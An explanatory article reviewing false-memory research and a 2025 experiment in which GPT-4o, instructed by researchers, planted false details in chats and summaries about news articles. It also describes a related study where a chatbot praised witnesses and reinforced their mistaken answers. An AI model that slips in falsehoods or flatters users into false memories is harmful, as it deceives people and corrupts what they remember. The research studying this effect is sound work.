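# "Slip Through the Chat": An Experiment on Chatbots That Plant False Memories

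## False memories and how psychologists study them

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether a chatbot can give people false memories of something they have just read. The five researchers had 180 people read an article, then gave most of them either a summary of it or a chat about it with a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and produces written replies. Some of the summaries and chats contained false details, and the people who had talked with the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories.

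One of the five researchers, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, has studied errors of this kind since the 1970s, and the experiment is a variation on a test she helped to establish. The test is based on the view that people reconstruct an experience when they remember it. They keep only parts of the experience and fill the gaps with expectations, general knowledge and things they have learned since. The result usually feels like a single memory, even when it mixes these sources.

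*Misinformation and Memory* (Loftus and Hoffman, 1989) illustrates the consequences with the story of a witness, Mike, who sees a robber leave a hardware store with a calculator and a hammer. Before the police arrive, another customer, Maria, mentions to him that the robber took a calculator and a screwdriver. When the police ask Mike whether the tool was a hammer or a screwdriver, he answers "screwdriver".

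If Mike now recalls seeing a screwdriver, he has a false memory, which is a recollection of something that did not happen or was not there. In the misinformation effect, a person's memory of an event or text becomes less accurate after they encounter misleading information about it, in this case Maria's remark. Mike may also have source confusion, which means remembering information but attributing it to the wrong source. He remembers a screwdriver from the conversation, not from the robbery. In the chatbot experiment, "false memory" has a narrower meaning, which is saying that a false point appeared in the article.

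### The three-step test

Psychologists usually study the misinformation effect in three steps. Participants see an event, receive partly false information about it, and then answer questions about the original event. The event can be presented as text. *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* lists written material alongside video clips, slides and audio recordings. The false information may come from a written description, the wording of a question, or an accomplice of the experimenters who talks with the participants. A comparison group goes through the same steps without the false information, because people make many mistakes about what they saw even when no one misleads them.

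Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, varied a single verb in a question about the speed of cars. In their first experiment, 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents and filled in a questionnaire after each. Nine of the students read the question "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Each of the other four groups of nine read the question with a different verb in place of "hit". The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

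The cars' real speeds affected the estimates much less than the verb did. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The students' average estimates were 37.7 miles per hour for the crash at 20, 36.2 for the one at 30, and 39.7 and 36.1 for the two at 40. People had little idea how fast the cars were going, so the verb could easily influence their estimates.

Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations for this result. A student unsure whether to say 30 or 40 might have chosen the higher number because of the word "smashed", without remembering the accident any differently. Or the word might have changed the memory itself, so that the student recalled a worse accident. If so, they reasoned, people should also "remember" other things that go with a bad accident, and they ran a second experiment to test this.

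This time 150 students watched a film of less than a minute that contained a four-second crash. Fifty were asked the speed question with the verb "smashed", fifty were asked it with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later they came back and, without seeing the film again, answered ten questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group with no speed question.

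The "smashed" group had also given higher speed estimates (an average of 10.46 miles per hour, against 8.00), so the verb may have made students more likely to report glass only by raising their estimates. Loftus and Palmer tested this by comparing students who had given similar estimates. For example, among those who had guessed 6 to 10 miles per hour, the probability of reporting glass was 0.27 after "smashed" and 0.09 after "hit". Across the whole range, the gap averaged about 0.12, down from 0.18 without the adjustment, so the higher estimates did not fully explain the verb's effect.

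They proposed that the memory of a complex event includes both what a person perceived at the time and what the person learned afterwards. Over time these merge until the person can no longer tell which source a detail came from.

The experiment is famous, but its main result is modest. Two thirds of the "smashed" group correctly said that they had seen no glass, and the groups differed by only nine or ten students. The experiment also doesn't quite rule out that some students inferred the glass rather than remembered it. A student who remembered little of the film a week later, except the word "smashed", might have worked out that there was probably glass and ticked "yes". The students who reported glass supplied that detail themselves, whereas in most later experiments, including the one with chatbots, the researchers state the false detail outright and then ask about it.

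### Altered memories or altered answers

Loftus and her colleagues took that more direct approach later in the 1970s. In a typical experiment, people saw a traffic accident at a stop sign and then read about it. The text mentioned a yield sign for some people and only "a traffic sign" for others. The misled group did worse when asked to choose between a stop sign and a yield sign. The researchers concluded that the false information had overwritten the original in memory. If they were right, even careful questioning could not recover the memory of the stop sign. As Loftus and Hoffman recall, this conclusion contradicted the textbook view that stored memories are permanent.

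Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that the results could be explained without any change to the original memory. Mike could answer "screwdriver" without having lost a memory of the hammer. He might never have noticed the hammer, and Maria's remark filled the gap. He might remember both tools but trust Maria's memory more than his own. Or he might have missed both the hammer and Maria's remark, and guessed.

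To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose that 40% of people remember the hammer, whether or not anyone misleads them. In the comparison group, the other 60% guess between hammer and screwdriver, half of them correctly, so the group scores 70%. In the misled group, suppose that half of that 60% remember hearing about a screwdriver and choose it. The remaining 30% guess, again half of them correctly, so the group scores 55%. The misled group scores 15 points lower even though the misleading information damaged no one's memory of the hammer.

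McCloskey and Zaragoza addressed this problem by removing the false detail from the answer choices. Their participants saw slides of a maintenance man who repaired a chair in an office with a tool, such as a hammer. Some then read that the tool was a screwdriver. At the end, everyone chose between a hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. On this modified test, a person who merely believes the story about the screwdriver cannot choose it and must rely on memory or guess, so both groups in the invented example would score 70%. The misled group should do worse only if the false information had damaged the memory of the hammer or made it harder to retrieve. In six experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference between the groups and concluded that there was no evidence of damage.

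Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, answered that the modified test might not be sensitive enough to detect memory damage, and reported a small effect with a more sensitive version. The objection has some merit, because guessing hides half of any loss. Suppose 40% of people remembered the hammer and misinformation erased that memory for a quarter of them. The share who remembered would fall to 30%, but the group's score would fall only from 70% to 65%, because half of those who had forgotten would still pick the hammer by luck. In McCloskey and Zaragoza's own six experiments, the comparison groups averaged 74.5% and the misled groups 71.5%, a small difference in the same direction.

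Other researchers switched to yes-or-no questions. In *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, Tversky and Tuchin (1989) asked separately about the original item, the false one and a new one. Misled people said yes to the original less often than others did. They were also more likely to say they had seen the false item than the original, and they were confident, which people who are guessing usually are not. Robert Belli estimated that misinformation in one of his experiments had removed about a fifth of the memories of the original item.

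Loftus changed her position in response. Loftus and Hoffman conceded McCloskey and Zaragoza's point that the answer "screwdriver" does not show that a memory of a hammer ever existed. They now thought that in most such experiments people mainly accept the false information and adopt it as their own memory, that damage to the original memory plays some part, and that pure guessing plays little or none. They also argued that acceptance deserved more attention than it received. A person who never noticed the tool and later sincerely recalls a screwdriver has acquired a new memory, and it hardly matters to a court whether an older one also exists.

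*Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) pooled 44 comparisons from experiments with the modified test in which scores were not already near the maximum. Only 14 showed a significant effect by themselves. Across all 44, though, misled groups averaged 71.7% correct and comparison groups 75.8%, a difference far too consistent to be due to chance. If people who remember nothing guess evenly, the 4.1-point gap means that about 8 people in 100 lost a memory they would otherwise have had, or roughly one in six of those who would have had it.

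Misinformation therefore probably does some damage to the original memory, but the pooled figure should be treated with caution because seven of the 14 significant results come from one researcher, Carla Chandler, and several of the others come from experiments with young children. The effect was also larger when people remembered the original fairly well, which makes sense because misinformation can't damage a memory that doesn't exist. Loftus and Hoffman point out that people whose memory of a detail is nearly perfect notice the contradiction and reject the false version. The vulnerable memories lie between these extremes, and a memory that is safe today may fade into that range later.

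A damaged memory is not necessarily erased. It may survive, but the person may recall a newer memory of the event instead. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), a team that included Loftus, looked for signs of this in brain activity in *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*. They scanned 57 participants who viewed picture stories, read accounts of them three hours later with some details changed, and took a memory test the next day. When tested on the changed details, participants chose the false version 42% of the time and an option that had appeared in neither the pictures nor the accounts 14% of the time.

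The researchers then compared patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain central to forming memories of events. When participants chose the false version, the pattern during the test resembled both the one from reading the false sentence and the one from seeing the original picture. Traces of both seemed to be present, which fits competition between memories better than overwriting. This evidence is indirect, and oddly, the hippocampus showed no such resemblance to the original picture when participants answered correctly. The researchers instead found the link between original information and correct answers in the lateral parietal cortex. Still, the idea of coexisting traces has gained ground. *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* also treats the original information as still accessible and attributes the errors to people picking the wrong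 trace at the test, which is a form of source confusion.

None of this lets a researcher tell from a single wrong answer how the person arrived at it. Someone who wrongly reports that a point appeared in an article may have missed the true version, forgotten it, or confused the article with what came after it.

### Details and whole events

People can misremember details such as a tool or a road sign, but they can also remember entire events that never took place. In 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of their childhood, all presented as coming from relatives. One account, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented, and about 25% of participants came to report remembering it fully or in part. When Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the "lost in the mall" study with 123 people in 2023, the figure was 35%.

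The two kinds of error seem to differ in more than degree. The review *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* reports that the tendencies to make them are only very weakly correlated, and that researchers suspect separate mechanisms produce them. The chatbot experiment tested memory for details of an article on a subject with no particular bearing on the reader's own life. Its results are therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot could persuade someone of a childhood event that never happened, and the 25% and 35% from the mall studies are an equally poor guide to how many false details a chatbot could slip into someone's memory of a news story.

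## How the experiment was run and what it found

Pataranutaporn and colleagues followed the three steps of a standard misinformation experiment but changed the second. Some participants encountered the false information in a conversation with a chatbot that could respond to whatever they wrote.

### From article to memory test

The researchers recruited 180 participants, half women and half men, through CloudResearch, an online service that finds people for studies. Their average age was 35. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the steps the participants went through. An imaginary participant, Dana, can illustrate them.

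Dana first reads one article, about shoplifting in the UK. The researchers assign articles at random, so she might instead have received one about elections in Thailand or drug development. She then does a short filler task, which psychologists use to put some time between the reading and what follows, and to stop participants from repeating the text to themselves.

A second random draw assigns Dana to one of five conditions. In the control condition, she goes straight to the memory test. In two others, she reads a summary of the article written by GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. The summary is accurate in one condition and mixes false points with true ones in the other. In the last two conditions, she discusses the article with the same model, which either keeps to the facts or slips in false points. Each condition had 36 participants, 12 for each article.

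Suppose Dana gets the misleading chatbot. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an undated post on a personal website, paraphrases what such a chatbot wrote about the shoplifting article. When the participant mentioned regulation, the chatbot responded with a rumour that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for funding surveillance of citizens. It then asked for the participant's view on the balance between security and privacy.

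In this example, the chatbot does not attribute the rumour to the article, so if Dana later says she read it there, she is showing source confusion. The rumour also adds to the article without contradicting it, unlike the screwdriver that replaced a hammer in the older experiments, so Dana has no memory of a true version that it could damage. If most of the false points were like this one, the experiment mainly measured how often people absorb something new and credit it to the wrong source, and the old dispute over whether misinformation overwrites memories has little bearing on the chatbot's effect.

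After the conversation, Dana answers 15 questions, each asking whether a point appeared in the original article. Ten of the points are key points from the article and five are false. She can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and she rates her confidence in each answer. A "yes" counts as a correct memory if the point is real and a false memory if it is false, so she can have at most five false memories.

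The questions are about what the article contained, not what is true. Dana could believe the rumour about the grants, remember that it came from the chatbot, and correctly answer "no". She could also answer "yes" without any feeling of having read the rumour, because she knows the conversation was about the article and might reasonably assume that the article contained whatever the chatbot brought up.

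People in the control condition can have false memories too, because some of the false points sound like things the article might have contained. The effect of the misinformation is the amount by which the other groups' scores exceed the control group's.

### What the groups remembered

The people who had talked with the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories of the five groups and also the fewest correct ones, so they had become worse at telling what was in the article from what was not. If the chatbot had merely made them readier to answer "yes", both scores would have risen, because someone who answers "yes" to all 15 questions reports five false memories and all ten correct ones.

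*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* reports that the rate of false memories was 2.92 times as high with the misleading chatbot as in the control condition. The post is a weak source for this number because its account of the experiment differs from Hedrih's. It says each participant read all three articles, whereas Hedrih reports one article per person. It also describes people who still believed the false points after being told the truth, but Hedrih's account of the procedure doesn't mention telling them the truth.

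Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show how many false memories people had. In an invented example, control participants say "yes" to an average of 0.5 of the five false points, and people who talked with the misleading chatbot say "yes" to 1.5. The rate has tripled, and the 36 people in the chatbot group have 54 false memories between them instead of 18. But the average person has gained one false memory and still doesn't accept most of the false points. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 would also be a tripling, but would add only one false memory for every five people.

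The misleading summary had a much weaker effect, and accounts of it seem to conflict. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it "increased false memory occurrence". Hedrih reports that people who read it had slightly more false memories than the control group and the two honest groups, but that the difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced a gap that large.

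Both statements can be correct. The average was higher in the misleading summary group, so "increased" is a fair description, but in the same sentence of the abstract the researchers use "significantly" only for the chatbot. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of its own that the misleading summary planted false memories.

It provides just as little evidence that misleading summaries are harmless. A single small experiment can easily miss the effect of written misinformation, and most of the comparisons that Payne and colleagues pooled missed it.

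Correct memories followed the same pattern. Pataranutaporn told the columnist Flam in 2025 that people who received misleading summaries or chats retained less of the real information. According to Hedrih, the drop after the misleading summary was again too small to distinguish from chance, so the claim is better supported for the chatbot than for the summary.

People who talked to the misleading chatbot had fewer correct memories than the control group, which is a little surprising because the conversation reviewed some of the true points and should have helped people remember them. The false points may have interfered with the true ones, or people may have noticed that something in the conversation didn't match the article and become warier of saying "yes" to anything. A longer gap before the test could also have contributed, since the control group had no conversation first.

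The confidence ratings offer some support for wariness. People who had talked with the misleading chatbot were less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups. Their overall confidence in what they recalled was also the lowest of the four groups that received a summary or a chat. Pataranutaporn told Flam that "People don't usually question their own memory", but these participants seem to have questioned theirs a little. The result does not fit well with the idea that the chatbot left people with vivid memories they were sure of. However, overall confidence combines answers about true and false points, so people may have been surer of some false memories than the average suggests.

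In a passage that Hedrih quotes, the researchers conclude that language models have a worrying capacity to give users false beliefs. This conclusion goes further than their test, which asked people what the article contained. Someone can remember a claim as part of an article while thinking that the article was wrong. Conversely, a person who believed that the grants were a cover for surveillance, but remembered hearing it from the chatbot, would count as having no false memory. The number of false memories could therefore be higher or lower than the number of false beliefs.

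### What each comparison isolates

The comparison between the misleading and the honest chatbot best isolates the effect of the falsehoods. In both conditions, people discussed the same articles with the same model, and the main difference was whether the model slipped in false points. The extra false memories after the misleading chatbot are therefore very likely due to those false points rather than to simply discussing an article with a chatbot.

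Comparisons with the control condition are harder to interpret because people who chatted went over the material again, spent more time on the study before the test, and, in the misleading condition, also received false points. A ratio such as 2.92 would reflect all of these differences together.

The most interesting comparison is between the misleading chatbot and the misleading summary, because it could show whether a conversation plants more false memories than a text does. The two groups have to be compared directly. The chatbot's effect was significant and the summary's was not, but two effects that barely differ can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. In their overview for the MIT Media Lab, where three of them worked on this and related experiments, the researchers report such a comparison, in which the chatbot produced significantly more false recollection than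 misinformation delivered as text.

This shows that the chatbot group had more false memories than the summary group, but we can attribute the difference to the conversational format only if both groups encountered the same false points equally often. Hedrih does not report how many false points each group encountered, and the numbers could differ. A chatbot responds to what people write, so one person's conversation might include all five false points and another's only two. It might also repeat a false point several times, while a summary would normally state it once.

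Suppose, for example, that people accept 30% of the false points they have encountered and 10% of those they have not, regardless of the format. If the summary contained three of the five tested points, its readers would average 1.1 false memories (three times 0.3 plus two times 0.1). If the chatbot mentioned all five, its users would average 1.5. The chatbot would appear more effective even though the format made no difference.

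The results could also understate the effect of conversation. If many of the conversations were short and covered only two or three of the false points, the chatbot produced more false memories from less misinformation. Checking this would require counting how often each tested point came up in each participant's conversation and in the summaries, then comparing people who had encountered the same points.

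Knowing whether the chatbot planted more false memories because it repeated itself is essential for explaining the result and for predicting whether a longer or more repetitive text would do the same. The cause may not matter much to someone worried about misleading chatbots, since the chatbot plants more false memories either way.

### What 36 people per group can reveal

Group size limits which effects the experiment could detect. With 36 people in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two group averages by about 0.24 standard deviations (the square root of 1/36 + 1/36), where a standard deviation measures how much individuals within a group vary.

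In an ordinary t-test at the 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is at least about twice that size, or 0.47 standard deviations. But a true difference of exactly 0.47 would reach this threshold only about half the time, because chance would push the observed difference below it as often as above. Researchers usually plan for an 80% probability of reaching the threshold, which requires a true difference of about 0.67 standard deviations. The table gives the probability for other true differences and the number of people per group needed to reach 80%.

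| True difference (standard deviations) | Chance of a significant result with 36 per group | People per group needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 394 |
| 0.3 | 24% | 176 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 64 |
| 0.67 | 80% | 36 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 26 |

In the invented case above, the control group averages 0.5 false memories and the misleading chatbot group averages 1.5. If the standard deviation is one false memory, the chatbot's effect is one standard deviation, which the experiment would almost certainly detect. If the misleading summary raised the average to 0.8, its effect would be 0.3 standard deviations. An experiment of this size would miss that effect about three times out of four, even though the summary would have increased false memories by 60%.

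The difference needed for 80% power may have been larger. Five groups make ten pairs, and testing all ten raises the risk of at least one false positive well above 5%. Researchers commonly compensate by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' public repository of survey data and analysis code lists a software package for comparing pairs of groups in this way. With one common, strict correction, the difference needed would be nearly 0.9 standard deviations.

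Statistically significant effects found in small groups also tend to be overestimates. If the true difference were 0.3 standard deviations, the observed difference would have to be at least 0.47 to be significant, more than one and a half times the true size. The difference between the misleading and honest chatbots may well be real and still shrink when someone repeats the experiment with more people.

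The experiment provides even weaker evidence about who is most vulnerable. Participants rated their familiarity with AI, their general, visual and verbal memory, and their distrust of official information, and the repository includes a separate analysis of factors that might moderate the effect. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* reports that more educated people were slightly more susceptible to false memories. There is little reason to rely on this finding. Education and the five ratings make six possible factors, and if none of them mattered, six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time. Flam reports that education did not seem to affect susceptibility in a related experiment by the same five researchers, which used AI-edited images.

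The experiment was also too small to show much about differences between the articles. Only 12 people in each condition read each article, and a comparison between two groups of 12 has 80% power only for differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. A chatbot might be much better at planting false details about Thai politics than about drug development, and the researchers might not be able to detect the difference.

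### How far the results extend

Participants took the test immediately after the summary or chat, so the results do not show how long the false memories lasted. They might fade within days, or they might become more common, because people often forget where they learned something before they forget the thing itself. In a related experiment by members of the same team, 200 people watched a video of a crime, and some then answered a chatbot's misleading questions about it. According to the MIT Media Lab's summary, the number of false memories the chatbot had induced was the same a week later, and people's confidence in them was still higher than in the control group. This makes rapid fading less likely, but remembering a crime on video is different from remembering an article about drug development.

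Hedrih points out that the participants got all their information from a single article. In daily life, people come across several sources on a subject, trust some more than others, and can check a point that affects them. Such checking should reduce false memories about subjects that people follow closely. It would help less with an article that someone reads once, discusses briefly with a chatbot and never thinks about again, and the experiment is a reasonable model of that situation.

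The topics had no particular personal relevance to participants, so many probably had little background knowledge of Thai elections or the funding of drug development to help them catch a false point. The results may therefore overstate the danger for a doctor who discusses an article about a familiar treatment.

The sample of falsehoods was also small, with five for each of three articles, or 15 in total. A few unusually believable ones could account for much of the chatbot's effect, and a different set might have produced a larger or smaller effect. A single version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, delivered all the falsehoods, and another model might be better or worse at working them into a conversation.

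## Why a conversation might plant more than a text

The misleading chatbot planted more false memories than the misleading summary, but the two differed in too many ways for the experiment to show why. The chatbot could respond to people and return to a false point, and the people using it had to write as well as read. Other experiments give some idea of which differences matter.

### Feedback and repetition

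Unlike a summary, a chatbot can tell people they are right. If this helps to plant false memories, a chatbot that confirms people's mistakes should produce more false memories than one that asks the same questions without commenting on the answers. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in the crime-video experiment, which simulated a witness interview.

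The 200 participants watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a store. After a filler task, the control group went straight to 25 questions that tested their memory of the video. A second group first completed an online survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false information. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

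The other two groups answered the same questions in a chat with what the researchers told them was an AI police chatbot. For one group, the chatbot followed a fixed script and moved to the next question after each answer. For the other, a large language model also replied to each answer, with instructions to agree with the person and reinforce what they had said. If someone said there was a camera, the chatbot might tell them they were correct, add that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' car, and praise their attention to detail. The question had mentioned the car only in passing, but the reply presented it as a fact in the investigation.

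The table gives the average number of false memories, out of a possible five, right after the interview and a week later.

| Condition | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot with generated replies | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The chatbot with generated replies produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition. Its users averaged 1.82 false memories out of a possible five, which gives the study's most quoted figure, that 36.4% of answers (not people) were misled. The control group made the same mistakes on 10.8% of its answers, so the chatbot accounts for about 26 of the 36.4 percentage points.

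People who took the misleading survey formed 0.54 more false memories on average than the control group. The scripted chatbot, which asked the same questions in a chat, added another 0.26, a difference that chance could easily explain. The generated replies then added 0.48. The chat format by itself made little detectable difference, even with the authority of a supposed police system, and the replies seem to have mattered more.

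Chan and colleagues had publicly registered the prediction that generated replies would plant more false memories than the script, which makes a chance result less likely. But the gap was only about 0.4 standard deviations and narrowly significant (P = 0.04), so it may be smaller if the experiment is repeated.

Over the following week, the control and survey groups gained false memories. The difference between the chatbot and control conditions shrank from 1.28 false memories to 0.82, and the ratio fell from 3.4 to 1.8. People in the control group may have forgotten more of the video and guessed more often, or the questions in the first test may have suggested false details to them. The figure of "three times as many" therefore applies only to the first test.

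The generated replies confirmed people's answers, praised them, repeated the false detail and added to it. We can't tell from the experiment which of these led to the false memories. Separating their effects would require, for instance, a chatbot that mentions the car again without confirming that there was one.

The chatbot in the 2025 experiment had a different task. It discussed an article and brought up false points itself, so people had usually not committed to a mistake that it could confirm. In the shoplifting example, it introduced the rumour about security grants and then asked for an opinion. Confirmation is therefore a weaker explanation in this experiment than repetition, which only requires the chatbot to return to the same point.

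The confidence ratings also suggest that the two chatbots worked somewhat differently. In the robbery study, people who received generated replies were about twice as confident as the control group in their false memories and about as confident as the control group in their true ones. People were less sure of their correct memories after the misleading chat about an article. Praise from a supposed police system may have reassured witnesses in a way that a discussion of an article did not.

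### Losing track of the source

A conversation might also make it harder to remember where a point came from. Psychologists think people work out the source of a memory from its features, such as how something looked, when and where they came across it, and how much mental effort it took. When memories from two sources have similar features, people fall back on cues such as how familiar something feels. In a chat, the article's points, the chatbot's additions and the user's own remarks all appear in the same window, often in similar language.

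In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people keep track of a chatbot's contributions. Each of 184 participants gave five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about every idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so that some items involved it at both stages, some at one stage and some at neither.

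About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each one they recognised, they said whether the idea and the sentence had come from them alone or from work with the chatbot.

People had the most trouble remembering sources when they had used the chatbot for only the idea or only the sentence. Compared with items they had produced entirely alone, the odds of correctly naming the source of an idea were 95% lower when the idea came from the chatbot and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the idea was the person's own and the chatbot helped with the sentence. People did somewhat better when they had used the chatbot for both, but still worse than when they had worked alone. They also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

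A 95% drop in odds means a smaller drop in accuracy. If people were right about 90% of their unaided ideas (an invented figure), the odds would be nine to one. Cutting them by 95% gives odds of 0.45 to one, or 31% correct. That is still a severe loss, although part of it could reflect a habit of answering "I did it myself" when in doubt, since that answer is always correct for unaided work. The researchers checked their findings with a computational model of source memory, which supported them.

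The study by Zindulka and colleagues makes it plausible that people in the 2025 experiment confused what the chatbot said with what the article said. It is weaker evidence that they did so more often than people who read a summary, because it tested whether people could, after a week, distinguish their own work from work done with an AI, and did not compare a chat with a text.

A summary might even cause more source confusion than a chatbot, because readers expect it to contain only what is in the article and so have good reason to attribute its false points to the article. A chatbot that mentions a rumour may seem to be adding something of its own. Source confusion can explain why people attributed false points to the article at all, but it does not clearly predict that the chatbot would plant more of them than the summary. Asking participants whether each point came from the article, the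 chatbot, both or neither would have tested this directly.

### The user's own part

People also help to decide what a chatbot tells them, and those who ask for something may think harder about the answer.

In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people recruited through a university network watched a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery, waited 15 minutes and then wrote a witness statement with help from GPT. Some used the default model, and others used a version that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour later, the participants answered questions about the video and about GPT, and the researchers interviewed them.

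Some users of the default version asked GPT for details they might have missed, although they had not been instructed to. Others built on what they already remembered or treated the model as a memory coach. Asking for missing details is risky because a model that has not seen the event can only supply plausible guesses, and the witness has already admitted a gap in memory that a guess can fill.

People using the default version were more likely to trust GPT's output if they believed they understood the event clearly. In the guided group, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the video matched their actual recall better. If these results hold up, they suggest that a careful interview protocol helps people judge their own memories.

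But 28 people are too few to establish much of this. With 14 people in each group, a comparison between groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations or more, and a correlation within one group has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant. Half of the participants used GPT daily, so their habits may not be typical. More importantly, everyone used GPT, so the study cannot show whether the model made anyone's memory worse. It does show that some people ask a chatbot to fill gaps in their memory, since a few cases are enough to establish that.

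Nobody has tested whether taking part in a misleading conversation plants more false memories than reading one. An experiment could give the transcript of each conversation to a second person. Both people would read the same false points, worded and repeated the same way, but only one would have written any of the messages. If the readers formed just as many false memories, what the chatbot wrote and how often it repeated itself would explain the effect. If they formed fewer, taking part would itself increase false memories.

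### When text is enough

People can form false memories without a conversation. In the robbery study, the survey gave no replies but still doubled the number of immediate false memories. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) showed 200 people a set of images and later either the same images or versions that AI had edited or turned into videos. AI-generated videos of edited images had the strongest effect, producing 2.05 times as many false memories as the control condition.

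The most striking result for text comes from Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. Adults in the United States watched a 25-second animation in which a red car approached a junction, turned and hit a pedestrian. In half of the conditions the junction had a stop sign, and in the other half it had a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary that named either the correct sign or the other one. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written it and others that a professional transcriber had. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original video.

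Reports of the study give different sample sizes because the figures come from different stages. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) gives 331, the number of people who finished both sessions. *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Хусаинов, 2026), an article on a Russian medical news site, reports that 360 people began the study and that the main analysis covered 328 after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks.

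The researchers deliberately created the misleading summaries by editing one of ChatGPT's better ones. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), they removed sentences about the details that differed between the two videos and inserted passages from other AI outputs, so that people who had seen a stop sign would read about a yield sign, and vice versa.

Among participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Participants averaged 91.4% on the other 11 questions, so they had not simply forgotten the video.

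The gap of 39 points overstates the harm, because the accurate summary had just reminded its readers of the right answer. Suppose that 28% of people remember the sign from the video and answer correctly whatever they read, 39% go along with the summary, and the remaining 33% guess and are right half the time. The group with the accurate summary would score 28 + 39 + 16.5, or 83.5%, and the misled group 28 + 16.5, or 44.5%, almost exactly the observed results. With no summary, the 39% would have to guess too, and the score would be 64%. In this model, the misleading summary lowers the score by about 20 points and the accurate one raises it by about as much.

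The model also assumes that no one's memory of the sign was damaged. The test offered the false sign as an answer, so McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection applies, and some of the 39% may have chosen that sign because they trusted the summary, without remembering the sign itself. Even so, a single written detail changed a large share of the answers. Why did the misleading summary have so little effect in the 2025 experiment?

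### Reconciling the two results

With 36 people per group, an experiment would detect a 39-point gap on a single question more than nine times out of ten, so sample size is not the main reason.

The age of the memory is a more plausible explanation. Participants in the 2025 study read the summary shortly after the article, when they could still notice that something was new, whereas Sim, Eiger and Kohno let a day or two pass. SmarterArticles notes that in the stop-sign experiments Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published in 1978, which had 1,242 participants, misleading information had a larger effect when it came just before the test than immediately after the event. We would expect this if people resist misleading information better while the original memory is fresh.

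Delay can't be the whole explanation, because the survey in the robbery study worked on the same day as the video. The survey's questions may also have drawn attention away from the false detail, since someone trying to remember a security camera is not thinking about whether there was a car. A summary, by contrast, states its false points openly.

The number of false details matters too. Sim, Eiger and Kohno changed one detail and asked everyone about it. The 2025 test counted false memories across five points, so four weak points could obscure the effect of one very convincing one. If a summary led 39% of readers to accept one false point and had no effect on the others, it would raise the average by at most 0.39 false memories. With a standard deviation of about one, similar to those in the robbery study, an experiment with 36 people per group would detect this only a little more than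 a third of the time. If all five points had been that convincing, the rise could have approached two false memories, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected it. Several falsehoods in one text may also make readers suspicious of the rest.

Finally, the 2025 test let people say they were unsure, while the road-sign test made people choose between two signs, one of which they had just read about. In the model above, 55.5% of the misled group answer incorrectly, but this includes 16.5% who simply guessed wrong. If all the guessers had said "unsure", the share of wrong answers would fall to 39%, and it would fall further if some people had followed the summary only because they had no better idea. The 2025 experiment also compared the summary with no summary, so its comparison group didn't get the boost that an accurate reminder gave the comparison group in the road-sign study.

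Of these explanations, delay matters most in practice, because people often read a summary long after the event or document it describes. Repeating the 2025 experiment with a day between the article and the summary or chat would show whether the summary then plants as many false memories as the chatbot. It might not, since an older memory should make people more vulnerable to both.

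## What the findings imply for manipulation through AI

Pataranutaporn and colleagues present their experiment as a warning about malicious chatbots, which someone has set up to deceive their users. They argue that someone can instruct a chatbot to mislead, that the chatbot can fit its falsehoods to what each user says, and that it can do this with many people at once.

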